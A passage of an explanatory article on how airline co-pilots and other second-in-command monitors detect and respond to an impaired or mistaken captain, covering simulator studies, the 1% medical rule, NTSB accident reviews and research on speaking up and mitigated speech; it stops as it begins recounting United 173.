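# Whether second-in-command monitors intervene when the person in charge is impaired or mistaken

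## The monitor's job and the steps of an intervention

A second-in-command monitor works under a person in charge, called the principal, and has duties that include watching the principal and acting if he or she fails. A machine can fill either role. Industries use this arrangement where a single lapse could kill many people, on the reasoning that two competent people will seldom fail at the same moment. The arrangement works only if the monitor intervenes when needed, and in many accidents the monitor was within reach of the controls but did not intervene.

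The standard example is the airline first officer, or co-pilot. Having two pilots on the flight deck is a main safeguard in commercial flying, according to *Aeromedical Concerns With Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025), a paper on proposals to let one pilot sleep while the other flies the cruise alone. Other trades have similar roles. A junior anaesthetist works under a senior one, watching the same patient and screens. A warship's executive officer ranks directly below the captain and takes command if the captain cannot. A train conductor does not drive, but on many railways can warn the driver or apply an emergency brake.

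### Who does what in a cockpit

Each airline pilot has one role set by rank and another set by task. The captain is the pilot-in-command, with final legal responsibility for the flight, and the first officer is the second-in-command. Either can be the pilot flying, who works the controls by hand or through the autopilot, while the other is the pilot monitoring, who watches the flight path, the aircraft's systems and the pilot flying. The pilot monitoring was usually called the "pilot not flying" until 2003, when the US regulator dropped that term to stress that this pilot has a job to do. Crews normally swap tasks from one flight to the next, so each pilot flies about half the time (Becker and Ayton, 2024, *Effects of Flight Crew Role Assignment on Aviation Accidents and Incidents*).

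Captains therefore monitor too, but they outrank the pilot they are monitoring. First officers have the harder job of monitoring a superior. They do part of that job, monitoring the captain's decisions, on every flight, because the captain has final authority no matter who is flying.

The authority gradient is the difference in rank, experience and standing between the principal and the monitor. Becker and Ayton give the example of the 1977 runway collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. Investigators named a steep gradient as a contributing factor because the captain had suppressed concerns that crew members raised.

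### Five steps, soft and hard

For a monitor to rescue a situation, five things have to happen:

1. The monitor notices a deviation, such as a wrong altitude, a wrong dose or a missing action.
2. The monitor judges that the principal has failed, and has not simply chosen another acceptable course.
3. The monitor speaks.
4. The principal hears, in the full sense of taking the point in and acting on it.
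5. If the principal does not act, the monitor takes over or halts the operation.

To notice a problem, a monitor needs an expectation to compare events with. The chapter *Flight Crew Incapacitation* in the *Manual of Civil Aviation Medicine* (2012), published by ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, sets a basic requirement that all crew members know at all times what should be happening to the aeroplane. ICAO values standard procedures partly for this reason. The first officer can spot departures from the standard profile when the captain flies it, but loses that reference if the captain improvises.

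A question, a warning or an objection is a soft intervention, because it leaves the decision with the principal. Taking control, halting the system or removing the principal is a hard intervention. Soft interventions can be forceful. OPSGROUP's *Fighting for Control*, an article for working pilots, describes a stage at which the monitor orders the other pilot to turn to a new heading immediately but does not touch the controls.

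In a standard hard intervention on an airliner, the pilot monitoring announces "I have control" and takes over. Crews do not always do this smoothly. Among 841 accidents and incidents from 2000 to 2020, Becker and Ayton found 22 in which the two pilots moved their controls in opposite directions at the same time.

Taking over also gives the monitor new tasks. ICAO lists three for the remaining crew, in this order: keep control of the aircraft, see to the incapacitated pilot (preferably by having the cabin crew remove him from the flight deck), then reorganise the cockpit and land. If the other pilot is conscious and offended, the monitor must also eventually deal with his hurt pride and bring him back into the work, which pilots rarely train for, according to OPSGROUP's *How many pilots can stick their hand up*. The article advises that avoiding a takeover is often better. Becker's (2024)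 doctoral thesis, *Flight crew teamwork and decision-making*, which draws on surveys of pilots, found a general reluctance to use hard interventions, so many pilots probably already feel the same way.

A breakdown at any of the five steps looks much the same from outside, because in each case the deviation continues. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, met this problem when it reviewed 37 major accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which it had faulted the crew. In *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), it identified 302 errors and put 70 of them in a separate category, in which one crew member had erred and another had failed to catch it. The board could not determine whether the second person had missed the error or had seen it and kept quiet. Flight recorders preserve what the crew said and what the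 aircraft did, but a lapse of attention or reasoning rarely leaves evidence.

The NTSB's letter to the regulator, *Safety Recommendation* (1994), groups failing to notice an error with failing to speak up about it, defining the class as a failure to "monitor and/or challenge" a colleague's faulty action or inaction. That was an honest way to handle the evidence, but the right remedy depends on which failure occurred. A clearer altitude display may help a first officer who did not notice the error, but it will do little for one who noticed and said nothing.

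The circumstances of an accident sometimes help show which step of an intervention failed. After an airliner hit trees on its final approach to Hartford, Connecticut, in 1995, the NTSB placed the first officer's lapse at the noticing step. It found that he would have been better able to see the deviation and call it out if he had been following the approach on the instruments. Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues quote that finding in *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring* as one sign of a wider problem.

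### The ways a principal can fail

ICAO defines incapacitation in two ways. The medical definition is a reduction in fitness that is likely to jeopardise the flight. The operational definition is any physical or psychological state or situation that harms performance. The operational definition suits a monitor better, because a monitor sees performance and has to guess at causes. A brief epileptic absence, a serious personal worry, fatigue, drugs and a heart disorder can all degrade a pilot's flying in similar ways, and ICAO adds that the other crew members often will not know which of these is the cause.

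Obvious incapacitation is a loss of function that others see at once. *Pilot Incapacitation*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, describes a case from July 2022. One minute after an Airbus A320 took off from Surabaya, Indonesia, the first officer, who was flying, saw that the captain had gone rigid. A medically qualified passenger found no signs of life. The first officer had no doubt that the captain could no longer do his job.

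Subtle incapacitation is partial or hidden. The pilot may look well but perform at a lower standard, and may not be aware that anything is wrong. Even complete loss of consciousness can be subtle. The pilot flying makes few control movements during an automatic approach, so a pilot who silently passes out while staying upright gives no sign until they miss an expected action. Milder impairment is even easier to explain away. ICAO observes that colleagues may blame poor handling on a lack of recent practice, and that the deficit may start to matter only when an emergency raises the demands on the pilot.

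Cognitive incapacitation is disordered or obstinate judgement in someone who can still move and answer. ICAO regards cases involving the captain as the most difficult. The cause may be psychological or physical, such as a brain tumour. In hindsight, there are often ample warning signs, because the behaviour tends to form a pattern over many flights. In ICAO's assessment, training in recognition and handover has been highly effective against physical incapacitation, but it seems less effective against cognitive incapacitation.

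Captains who are not impaired can also make honest mistakes. In 1994 an airliner approaching Charlotte, North Carolina, met a sudden change of wind. The captain gave an incorrect order, the first officer did not question it, and 37 people died in the crash. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counts this as a failure of crew resource management, the training that teaches crews to question one another. That may well be right, but the first officer may also not have realised in those few seconds that the order was wrong.

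Many honest errors are failures to act, such as continuing a poor approach that the crew should abandon. The NTSB considered these especially hard for a first officer to catch. The error doesn't happen at one clear moment, and the captain may be about to act, so the first officer waits.

The remaining kind is deliberate rule-breaking. ICAO calls the "maverick" pilot an old problem and quotes a chief medical officer who told a symposium in the 1980s that aviation attracts eccentrics and owes its progress to them. He thought the boundaries between normality, eccentricity and psychiatric disorder were very hard to draw, and that people not uncommonly cross them from day to day. A first officer on a night approach will find it even harder than a specialist to draw them.

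Different kinds of captain failure call for different responses. A spoken warning may be enough to correct an honest error. An unconscious captain cannot respond to one, an obstinate captain may acknowledge it and change nothing, and a captain who is knowingly breaking a rule already knows what the first officer would tell him. A monitor who doesn't know which of these problems they face cannot judge whether another warning is worth the seconds it takes.

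Familiarity with the captain would help monitors, but they often lack it. In the NTSB's review, 11 of the 15 accidents with the relevant information happened on the first day the captain and first officer had flown together. Those first officers had very little to compare the captain's behaviour with, although this does not show that unfamiliarity caused the accidents. Monitors cannot yet rely on instruments instead, because sensors and algorithms for detecting physical or cognitive incapacitation are unavailable or not reliable enough, according to *Aeromedical Concerns With Extended Minimum Crew Operations*.

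Under that uncertainty, a monitor can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is intervening when the principal was right, and a miss is failing to intervene when the principal was wrong. A monitor who acts on weaker evidence will have fewer misses but more false alarms, and only better evidence reduces both. The harm from a false alarm also depends on the step of the intervention. A needless question causes brief irritation, while needlessly taking the controls can itself endanger the aircraft.

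### A captain who descended through his altitude

In *Flight Crew Incapacitation*, ICAO quotes a report that shows these steps in an ordinary cockpit. A crew member sent it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs to collect voluntary accounts of incidents from flight crews. The captain was flying and the reporter was monitoring. The aircraft twice descended below the altitude that air traffic control had assigned, once by 400 feet and once by 500. Controllers commonly keep aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically, so a 500-foot error could use up half the separation from traffic below.

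Noticing caused no difficulty. The assigned altitude is a number, the altimeter shows another number, and the reporter saw the discrepancy both times.

Judging what was wrong was harder. The captain's speed and heading control were also imprecise, and he missed several radio calls as if he had not heard them. Later, on the telephone, the reporter described his reactions to the altitude calls as almost catatonic. But other aspects of the trip were reasonably normal. Airline crews learn to suspect incapacitation when calls go unanswered, and African Pilot (2025) reported that the pilots' federation still uses two unanswered prompts as its warning sign. This captain did respond, though late. The quoted account doesn't make clear whether the reporter concluded during the flight or only afterwards that the captain was unwell.

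The reporter made every required call-out and then, on both occasions, also told the captain that they were going through their altitude.

The intervention partly failed at the step of being heard. The captain responded to the calls, but slowly, and only after the aircraft had already gone hundreds of feet too low. Each late correction gave the monitor a reason to think that speaking had worked and to leave the controls alone. The need to take over would have been clearer if the captain had ignored the calls altogether.

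The quoted account mentions no takeover, which could be counted as a missed intervention. The case for taking the controls was surely stronger on the second occasion, with the first fresh in the monitor's mind. But taking them just as the captain began to level off might have left both pilots pulling at once, and the monitor might have found the decision hard to explain afterwards. The account also comes only from the monitor, who has some interest in showing that he or she made every call.

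ICAO says the case "may be" an example of cognitive incapacitation. It fits the category imperfectly, because ICAO describes a pilot who still answers when spoken to, and this one barely did. Fatigue or a hearing problem could have caused much of the same behaviour. In a second report, printed beside the first, another pilot described a captain who had several altitude deviations on their first trip together. The pilot flew with that captain for the rest of the month, saw the same lapses recur, including the need for repeated reminders to sign paperwork, and concluded that the captain had a serious and persistent problem. The pilot called it "subtle" incapacitation, and ICAO classed that case as cognitive too.

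## How often co-pilots take over from an incapacitated captain

Researchers can stage an incapacitation in a flight simulator and count how often the other pilot prevents a crash. The results of the two best-known sets of trials differ by a factor of a hundred. At United Airlines, around 1970, about a quarter of the simulated flights crashed. At a British airline whose medical director published his results in 1984, 1 in 400 did. Regulators relied on something close to the British figure when they decided how healthy an airline pilot has to be, so it matters which figure is closer to what happens on real flights.

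### The United Airlines study

Three doctors, Harper, Kidera and Cullen, ran two simulator studies at United, one of obvious incapacitation and one of subtle incapacitation. Later accounts often merge the two, but Flight Safety Foundation's *In-flight Medical Incapacitation and Impairment of U.S. Airline Pilots* (2005), by DeJohn, Wolbrink and Larcher of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), distinguishes them. The alarming results came from the study of subtle incapacitation, in which 25% of the sessions ended in an accident and crews took 1.5 minutes on average to detect the problem.

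*Dyads and Triads at 35,000 Feet* (Foushee, 1984) describes a simulator study in which captains feigned subtle incapacitation at a fixed point on the final approach, in poor weather and visibility. About a quarter of the flights hit the ground because, "for some reason", the first officers did not take control.

*Are there two pilots in the cockpit?* (Fabre, 2018), a popular article, describes the captains as pretending to lose consciousness. This could be accurate, since a pilot can pass out silently while sitting upright, but readers may picture a captain slumped over the controls and a first officer doing nothing. The United result provides little evidence about what first officers do in that situation.

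Foushee takes the study as evidence that first officers are reluctant to overrule captains. But given the detection time, some first officers may have hit the ground while still working out what was wrong, before deciding whether to take over. An airliner on a normal approach descends at roughly 700 feet a minute, so it loses about 1,000 feet in a minute and a half. The 25% figure includes all failed rescues, and the share caused by reluctance is unknown.

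*Flight Crew Incapacitation*, the ICAO manual chapter, describes an early series of 81 simulated incapacitations, some obvious and some subtle. These were probably the United trials. They showed that pilots first needed a way to detect subtle incapacitation before it became critical, and then an organised way to handle it. This also suggests that noticing the incapacitation is a large part of the problem. If these were the United trials and about half the cases were subtle, about 10 of those 40 simulated flights crashed, and with a sample that size the true crash rate could be from about 14% to 40%.

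The crews that crashed in the simulator objected that they "wouldn't let it happen in a real airplane". They may be right, since a pilot in a real aircraft has far more reason to act. But taking the controls from a healthy captain also has far more serious consequences in a real aircraft, so simulator results could either understate or overstate how often co-pilots take over.

### Chapman's 1,300 exercises

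Chapman, the British medical director, had a much larger sample. During routine competency checks, his airline staged more than 1,300 subtle incapacitations of the pilot flying, all at critical phases of flight. In 500 of these, the crew also had to handle major aircraft failures. Observers judged that 15 of the 500 would have put a real flight at risk and eight would have ended in an accident. In the other 800, the incapacitation was the only problem. Ten of those would have put safety at risk and two would have ended in an accident, which gives the figure of 1 in 400.

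ICAO gives a more favorable account, saying that the second pilot "successfully took control" on the other 399 occasions out of 400. But the observers counted about 1 exercise in 80 that went badly enough to endanger the flight, even without added failures.

DeJohn and colleagues point out a more serious weakness. Chapman's pilots knew that somebody would become incapacitated at some time during each drill.

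### Where the hundredfold gap comes from

Chance explains some of the gap. Two accidents in 800 exercises is so few that the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 110. But even if chance made Chapman's crews look better than they were and United's look worse, the rates would still differ more than tenfold.

Workload also explains some of the difference. United's first officers were flying an approach in bad weather, and in Chapman's data the accident rate was higher when the aircraft also had a major failure (1.6%, compared with 0.25% without one). But even crews dealing with both an incapacitated colleague and a major failure had about one-sixteenth the accident rate of United's crews.

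Expectation probably matters more. A first officer who knows that the other pilot is about to fall ill has little left to notice or judge. He is waiting for a missed call, which he might otherwise put down to inattention. United's crews needed a minute and a half, so they evidently had no such warning. ICAO accepts that forewarning made Chapman's results too favourable, and for its own calculations it assumes 1 failure in 100 instead of 1 in 400, a fourfold allowance that is a round number rather than a measured one.

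Training also changed between the two studies. The United doctors and a United captain, Orlady, later developed some of the first incapacitation training, and in the 1970s ICAO required such training for two-pilot operations. Chapman's pilots therefore had preparation that United's crews lacked, and had very likely learned to treat two unanswered remarks as a warning sign. Fabre thinks a repeat of the United study would now give less worrying results. That is a reasonable guess, but Chapman's trials can't confirm it, because his crews had been forewarned as well as trained.

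Rank may also have helped Chapman's crews. United simulated the incapacitation of captains, so the rescuer was always the junior pilot. Chapman simulated the incapacitation of the pilot flying, who can be either the captain or the first officer, and when a first officer is incapacitated, the captain takes over. Besco, a retired airline captain and psychologist, observed in *Subtle Incapacitation Of Pilots* (1990) that everyone understands a captain who says "I've got it", whereas co-pilots had no universally accepted way to take over from a captain. He added that most captains constantly watch their subordinates for substandard work, while formal training for subordinates to watch captains was only about a decade old. If Chapman's 800 exercises included many rescues by captains, 1 in 400 understates the failure rate for first officers.

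Both airlines called their simulated incapacitations subtle, but an exercise with subtle symptoms can still be easy to resolve, because a pilot acting ill during a competency check will presumably let go of the controls. Pope (1988), in *Order in the Cockpit*, an article for flight crews, imagines a harder case, in which a captain drifts off the approach path while looking "perfectly normal, intent on the gauges". The other pilot speaks twice, gets no answer and takes the controls. The captain then comes round, remembers only that his instruments were centred, and does not let go.

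Forewarning and training seem to matter more than the other factors, though the published results don't show how much each contributed. A failure rate of 1 in 400 is surely too low for a first officer who hasn't been warned. One in four may be too high for a trained first officer today, but it comes from the more realistic test of whether a monitor will notice.

### The 1% rule

Aviation medicine uses these simulator results to decide which pilots are fit to fly. The 1% rule allows a pilot to fly in a two-pilot crew if the risk of incapacitation over the coming year is no more than 1%. The European Joint Aviation Authorities adopted it as the basis of their medical risk assessments. ICAO derives it as follows:

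1. Some states set a target of at most one fatal accident, from all causes, in 10 million flying hours.
2. They allotted a tenth of that risk to human failure, and a tenth of the human share to medical incapacitation. Incapacitation may therefore cause one fatal accident in a billion hours.
3. A flight lasts one hour, and only the first and last three minutes are critical. If incapacitations strike at random, one in ten falls within those six minutes.
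4. Of the incapacitations in those minutes, one in 100 ends in a fatal accident because the second pilot does not save the flight.
5. Only one incapacitation in 1,000 is then fatal (1/10 × 1/100), so each pilot may have an incapacitation rate of one in a million hours.
6. A year has 8,760 hours, or roughly 10,000. One in a million per hour is therefore about 1% a year.

Step 3 depends on the second pilot as much as step 4 does. A pilot's incapacitation during cruise is harmless only because another pilot is awake and has time to land. This is one difficulty with the proposals for single-pilot cruising that *Aeromedical Concerns With Extended Minimum Crew Operations* examines.

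If the second pilot fails one time in four, as in United's result, then step 4 implies that one incapacitation in 40 leads to a fatal accident (1/10 × 1/4). To stay within one fatal accident in a billion hours, each pilot's incapacitation rate must fall to one in 25 million hours, or about 0.04% a year. The table repeats the calculation for each failure rate.

| Source of the failure rate | Second pilot fails | Incapacitations that are fatal | Tolerable risk per pilot per year |
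|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman, incapacitation alone | 1 in 400 | 1 in 4,000 | 4% |
| ICAO's assumption | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| Chapman, with major aircraft failures | 1 in 62.5 | 1 in 625 | 0.6% |
| United, subtle incapacitation | 1 in 4 | 1 in 40 | 0.04% |

If pilots at the 1% limit kept flying and takeovers failed one time in four, incapacitation would cause one fatal accident every 40 million hours. That rate is 25 times the medical target and a quarter of the rate allowed for fatal accidents from all causes.

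This is too pessimistic as a forecast, because United's figure applies only to subtle incapacitation on a difficult approach. A fairer calculation combines the two rates. If second pilots fail in a quarter of subtle cases and in 1 in 400 of the others, the average exceeds ICAO's 1 in 100 once subtle cases make up more than about 3% of the incapacitations that strike in critical minutes. That threshold is low, and nobody has good figures for the true share, because subtle cases are the ones that crews overlook.

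The other assumptions overstate the risk in some ways and understate it in others. Six critical minutes are a tenth of a one-hour flight but a hundredth of a ten-hour one, so the rule is cautious for long flights in this respect. But either pilot might fall ill, and ICAO notes that if both are at the limit, the chance that one of them becomes incapacitated in a given hour is two in a million, double the figure in the derivation. Some experts have nevertheless proposed looser limits of 2% a year or more.

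### Deaths and illness on real flights

Co-pilots are not forewarned of real incapacitations, but records of these events are sparse. In a 1969 review, Buley counted 17 airline pilots who died on duty between 1961 and 1968, all of heart disease. Five of the deaths led to accidents, four of which killed a total of 148 people. Another five nearly led to accidents. Time magazine reported that more than 80 people died in a 1966 crash at Ardmore, Oklahoma, after a pilot had a heart attack while landing.

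Between 1993 and 1998, five pilots on US scheduled airlines died in the cockpit, all of cardiovascular disease. None of the deaths led to damage or an operational incident. ICAO says incapacitation training has "undoubtedly" reduced the risk.

It probably has, but these deaths are weak evidence for it. If the 1960s accident rate of 5 in 17 had still applied, there would have been about a 17% chance of five deaths in a row without an accident. Aircraft, autopilots and medical screening also changed over those thirty years.

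Buley's cases also fit badly with the 1% rule's assumption that incapacitation happens at random times during a flight. Seven of the 17 deaths happened on the ramp, where aircraft park. Of the other ten, four happened on approach and one during the landing roll, so half fell in or near the critical minutes, while the rule assumes a tenth. If half were the true share, ICAO's calculation would tolerate a risk of only 0.2% a year. Ten cases are too few to establish the true share, and a 1991 survey of British pilots by James and Green fits the rule better. Only about 11% of the incapacitations in that survey happened outside cruise, climb, descent and time on the ramp, and that 11% covers all other phases, including take-off and landing.

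DeJohn and colleagues found 50 medical events on 47 flights in the US record for 1993 to 1998. They classed 39 as incapacitations, in which the pilot could no longer perform any duties, and 11 as impairments, in which the pilot could still do limited work such as reading checklists. FAA's *Aerospace Medicine Technical Reports* lists seven flights on which the events seriously affected safety. Two of the seven ended in nonfatal accidents.

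Both accidents occurred among the 11 impairments, and none of the 39 complete incapacitations led to an accident. In one accident, a pilot's monovision contact lenses, which correct one eye for distance and the other for close work, impaired his vision on approach. The other resulted from crew fatigue.

That pattern contradicts a 1975 argument by two French researchers, Raboutet and Raboutet, that incapacitation causes an accident only if it is sudden and total, affects the pilot at the controls and strikes at a critical phase of flight. In the American accidents, the incapacitation was neither sudden nor total. A second pilot has no way to see that a colleague is misjudging depth, and a tired crew may have no rested member to monitor the others. Two accidents are a small sample, but they are the kind the United study would lead one to expect.

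Estimates of how often the second pilot succeeds depend heavily on how many incapacitations without an accident the records include. When Lane added 51 of these to Buley's 17 cases in 1971, the share ending in an accident fell from 29% to 7%. In the later US data it was 4%.

Even that count probably misses many successful rescues. The US study recorded about one event per 1.7 million flight hours, but incapacitation looks common in anonymous pilot surveys. In a 1967 survey of about 5,000 airline pilots, 27% reported significant incapacitation in flight. James and Green found 29% among 1,251 pilots, asking only about episodes severe enough for another crew member to take over the pilot's duties. Stomach and bowel trouble was the leading cause, and pilots judged that safety was definitely affected in only 3% of cases.

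These surveys cover only active pilots, so they leave out anyone whom an illness killed or grounded. In most of the episodes, the sick pilot had time to hand over. ICAO quotes a captain who developed severe abdominal pain between Las Vegas and Los Angeles, turned command over to his first officer and lay on the cockpit floor while the first officer landed. A first officer in that position has the captain's permission and doesn't need to detect the problem or overrule anyone.

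*Foundations of operator state monitoring system development in aviation*, a paper on sensors that track a pilot's condition, also notes that official figures omit some impairments because they seem minor or because the second pilot resolves them. Leaving out the cases that the second pilot resolved makes monitors look less effective than they are. The figures can also miss failures, which has the opposite effect, because investigators may attribute a crash to pilot error when subtle impairment caused it, especially if the impairment left no trace in the body.

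In 1979 a commuter airliner crashed in the north-eastern United States after its captain apparently became incapacitated and the first officer did not take control. The captain was a vice-president of the company, and the first officer was a new recruit still on probation. Foushee thinks intimidation kept the first officer from taking over, and it may have. But the captain also had a history of not acknowledging what other pilots said to him. Because silence was normal for him, the first officer may have been slow to notice that something was wrong.

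### Three recent cases

In July 2022, a Citilink captain became unresponsive just after take-off from Surabaya, and the first officer returned to the airport with all 171 passengers unhurt. The circumstances made it easy to take over. Flight Safety Foundation's *Incapacitation After Takeoff* notes that the event closely resembled a standard simulator exercise, in which the instructor privately tells one pilot to stop responding during or soon after take-off. The first officer was also already flying, according to SKYbrary, so he didn't have to take the controls from the captain. The case therefore provides little evidence of how a first officer would act when the captain is flying and looks well.

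Captains can find subtle signs hard to interpret too. In January 2008 the first officer of a Boeing 767 reported late for duty in Toronto and appeared "quite harried" to his commander, according to Flight Safety Foundation (2009). He later became incapacitated in flight. The commander had the authority to act on what he noticed, but when a colleague arrives late and looks harried, the lateness is usually the only reason.

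About half a century after the United study, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that National Jet Systems' training did not teach crews to identify and respond to subtle physical or cognitive incapacitation. The airline did have procedures for recognising and managing incapacitation (*National Jet Systems pilot incapacitation training*, investigation AO-2023-026). In *Pilot Incapacitation Revisited* (1984), Orlady had called cognitive incapacitation the newest challenge, but wrote that a multi-pilot crew could "virtually" eliminate the risk from incapacitation. ICAO now makes the same claim for physical incapacitation, provided that airlines train their pilots to cope with it.

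By March 2024 the airline had added subtle and cognitive incapacitation to its training and emergency procedures. Its pilots now also practise putting on oxygen masks and wearing them while they fly an approach, land and taxi to the gate. The airline also reviewed its smoke and fumes checklist and began adding material on histotoxic hypoxia, in which a poison stops the body's cells from using oxygen. The 1% rule does not cover fumes, because it assumes that one pilot is well when the other fails, and fumes can affect both pilots since they breathe the same air.

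## When the captain is mistaken: silence or warnings unheeded

A first officer has a different problem when the captain is healthy but wrong, because the captain can still explain himself and is usually right. Two large studies of accident records counted different things, so their findings about what monitors do in this situation can both be true even though they seem to conflict. In 31 of 37 American accidents, investigators found that a crew member had failed to monitor or challenge a colleague's error. In 170 of 172 accidents from around the world, psychologists found that somebody in the cockpit had voiced a safety concern.

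### How investigators coded an unchallenged error

The American figure comes from the NTSB's review of accidents between 1978 and 1990. Large US airlines had 293 accidents in those years. The board carried out major investigations of 75 and blamed the crew, at least in part, for 37.

For those 37, the board listed every action that a crew member did wrong, did inadequately or failed to do. It classed 232 of these as primary errors, which did not depend on anyone else's mistake. The other 70 were failures to monitor or challenge.

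The investigators found these failures by comparing what the monitor should have said with what the voice recorder picked up. One airline's procedures required the pilot monitoring to call out any approach speed more than 10 knots too high, especially close to the ground. Radar data showed the aircraft flying well above that limit. The transcript contained no call from the first officer, so the investigators recorded a failure to challenge.

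In 53 of the 70 monitoring failures, the board had named the uncaught error as a cause of the accident. In another 12, the error was a contributing factor. In 19 accidents, a monitoring failure followed the last error that the board considered causal, and catching that error was often the crew's final chance to avoid the crash.

First officers made 54 of the 70 failures, captains made ten, and flight engineers made six. First officers would have the largest share anyway, because captains were flying in more than 80% of these accidents.

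Some kinds of error went unchallenged much more often than others. The table shows the four most common kinds, with shares calculated from the board's counts. A "situational awareness" error here means flying to the wrong target, such as descending below 3,000 feet before the aircraft has lined up with the runway's guidance beam. A tactical decision error is a poor choice, or a failure to change plan when the situation requires it.

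| Primary error | Number | Recorded as unchallenged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| Tactical decision | 51 | 28 | 55% |
| Aircraft handling | 46 | 9 | 20% |
| Procedure | 73 | 11 | 15% |
| All eight types | 232 | 70 | 30% |

These shares are minimums. The board recorded a monitoring failure only when it had enough evidence, and when one failure covered several similar errors made at nearly the same time, the board linked it to only one of them. The remaining 162 errors therefore include many that nobody challenged.

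The gap between decisions and procedures is still large enough to take seriously. Captains made 49 of the 51 tactical decision errors. The most common was failing to abandon an approach, which happened 16 times in ten accidents. In its letter to the regulator, the NTSB contrasted this with forgetting to switch on a transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft to radar. Whether the transponder is on is a matter of fact, but a first officer who tells the captain to abandon an approach is disputing the captain's judgement, and may worry that the captain will hear it as a challenge to his authority.

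The board's category also included late challenges, so its count combines them with cases of silence. At least five of the 70 entries describe a concern that the monitor did not raise in time, including one in which the monitor "delayed" challenging an improper descent path.

The category covers failures to notice and to speak, but some failures to take over are listed elsewhere. On one flight, the captain let the aircraft slow towards a stall, in which the wings can no longer hold it up. The first officer challenged him, got no response and did not take the controls. The board classed this as an error of resource management, so it is not among the 70.

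### Voiced concerns in 170 of 172 accidents

Safety voice is speaking up about a perceived hazard, and safety listening is how the person addressed responds. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) uses transcripts of cockpit recordings from accidents between 1962 and 2018 to examine how often each occurs in real emergencies. The accidents involved airlines from 42 countries and killed about 11,000 people, roughly 15% of all deaths in commercial and corporate flying over that period.

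The researchers analysed 14,128 conversational turns by captains, first officers and flight engineers. A turn is everything one person says before someone else speaks. Assistants marked a turn as safety voice if the speaker raised a potentially dangerous situation or expressed concern. Routine checklist talk did not count unless it contained a concern. For each warning, the assistants then looked at the next three turns and scored the response:

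- 2 if someone took immediate action;
- 1 if someone agreed aloud;
- 0 if nobody responded to the concern;
- −1 if someone disagreed or responded negatively.

On average, 14% of the turns in a transcript contained safety voice. Only two transcripts had none. One was from Air India 182, which a bomb destroyed, so its crew may have had nothing to warn about.

Noort and colleagues conclude that accidents do not necessarily result from a lack of safety voice. This usefully corrects the popular picture of a first officer sitting in silence while the captain flies into a mountain. But first officers may not have spoken up in all 170 accidents, because a flight was counted even if only the captain voiced concern.

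The transcripts also run up to the end of the accident, when the danger may be obvious to everyone. On one US Air Force flight, the co-pilot remarked that there were a lot of birds, and the captain agreed. The crew did not react in time, and 24 people died. The exchange counts as safety voice, but it came too late to help much. The near-universal safety voice in these accidents is therefore hard to compare with the earlier finding that people raise about 44% of their safety concerns. That figure is also a share of concerns, while a transcript was counted as containing safety voice if it included one voiced concern.

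The evidence on listening is more mixed than the paper's discussion suggests. Noort and colleagues write that crews frequently listened poorly to the first warnings in a transcript, and that this reduced later warnings. In 33 accidents, crew members repeatedly ignored or rejected warnings, up to 33 times in one transcript. Crews listened less well to junior members than to captains. But in 82 accidents every response was favourable, and the average score was 0.89, close to the score for spoken agreement.

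Captains sometimes agreed with a first officer's concern but did not change what they were doing. As Tower Air 41 prepared to take off, the first officer remarked that the captain probably wouldn't be able to get much of an engine run-up. The captain agreed and said they would do the best they could. The coders scored this as a favourable response, although the captain carried on as before.

The link between poor listening and speaking up less was statistically significant but small. Differences in listening accounted for about 4% of the variation in how much crews spoke up, and for a similar share among junior members alone. The test compared whole transcripts, so it doesn't show that silence followed a rebuff. A first officer who has been brushed aside twice may plausibly hesitate to try again, but these figures are only weak evidence of that.

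The share of turns is also an awkward measure of willingness to speak, because it depends on how the captain responds. A first officer can stop after one warning if the captain listens, but may repeat it four times if the captain ignores him. His transcript will then show more safety voice, even if he was no more willing to speak.

### Hints and mitigated speech

The two studies differ most on indirect warnings. The NTSB removed the airlines' names from its list of errors, but one set of entries clearly matches Air Florida 90, which crashed in Washington in January 1982 after taking off with snow or ice on its wings. During the take-off run, the first officer told the captain that the engine instruments were giving abnormal readings, but the captain continued.

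The board recorded an error by the captain, who failed to reject the take-off after the first officer notified him. It also recorded that the first officer failed to challenge the captain, because he "did not suggest rejected takeoff". Under the psychologists' rules, the first officer's remark about the instruments would count as safety voice. Both descriptions of him are fair, because he spoke about the problem but did not say what he wanted the captain to do.

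Linguists call this kind of softening mitigated speech. The psychologists Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu studied how pilots word requests and corrections to each other, and found that captains tended to give commands while first officers tended to hint. The table gives invented wordings of one warning at their main levels of directness, for a crew that is circling near an airport and running low on fuel.

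| Level | Wording |
|---|---|
| Command | "Turn towards the runway now." |
| Shared obligation | "We need to start the approach now." |
| Suggestion | "Let's start the approach." |
| Question | "When would you like to start the approach?" |
| Preference | "I'd be happier if we started the approach soon." |
| Hint | "Fuel's getting a bit low." |

A hint is a sensible choice when the first officer might be wrong. If the captain is already managing the fuel, the false alarm embarrasses nobody and does almost no harm. But if the captain has missed the problem, he has to recognise the hint as a warning, which he may not do if he is busy, then infer that the first officer wants a change and decide what it should be.

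On TWA Flight 514, which was flying too low, the first officer complained that he hated "the altitude jumping around" on the instrument and later that watching it gave him a headache. The captain, who was trying to see the ground, did not acknowledge either remark. Noort and colleagues treat the remarks as repeated attempts to share a concern, but an investigator would probably not count them as a challenge to the aircraft's altitude.

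*The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) describes a similar concept from more recent research, "muted voice", in which people hint at a concern without pressing it. The term is useful because it covers responses between a challenge and silence.

Indirect wording cannot explain the whole disagreement. The NTSB asked whether a monitor had challenged each error, while the psychologists asked whether anyone on the flight had raised any concern. If a crew discussed the weather at length but never mentioned that the aircraft was too fast, the flight would have plenty of safety voice and an unchallenged error. How much each difference contributes is unknown, but applying both sets of rules to the same transcripts could show it.

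### United 173 and Kalitta 808

On 28 December 1978, United Airlines flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, while its crew dealt with a landing-gear problem and prepared the cabin for an emergency landing. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people.

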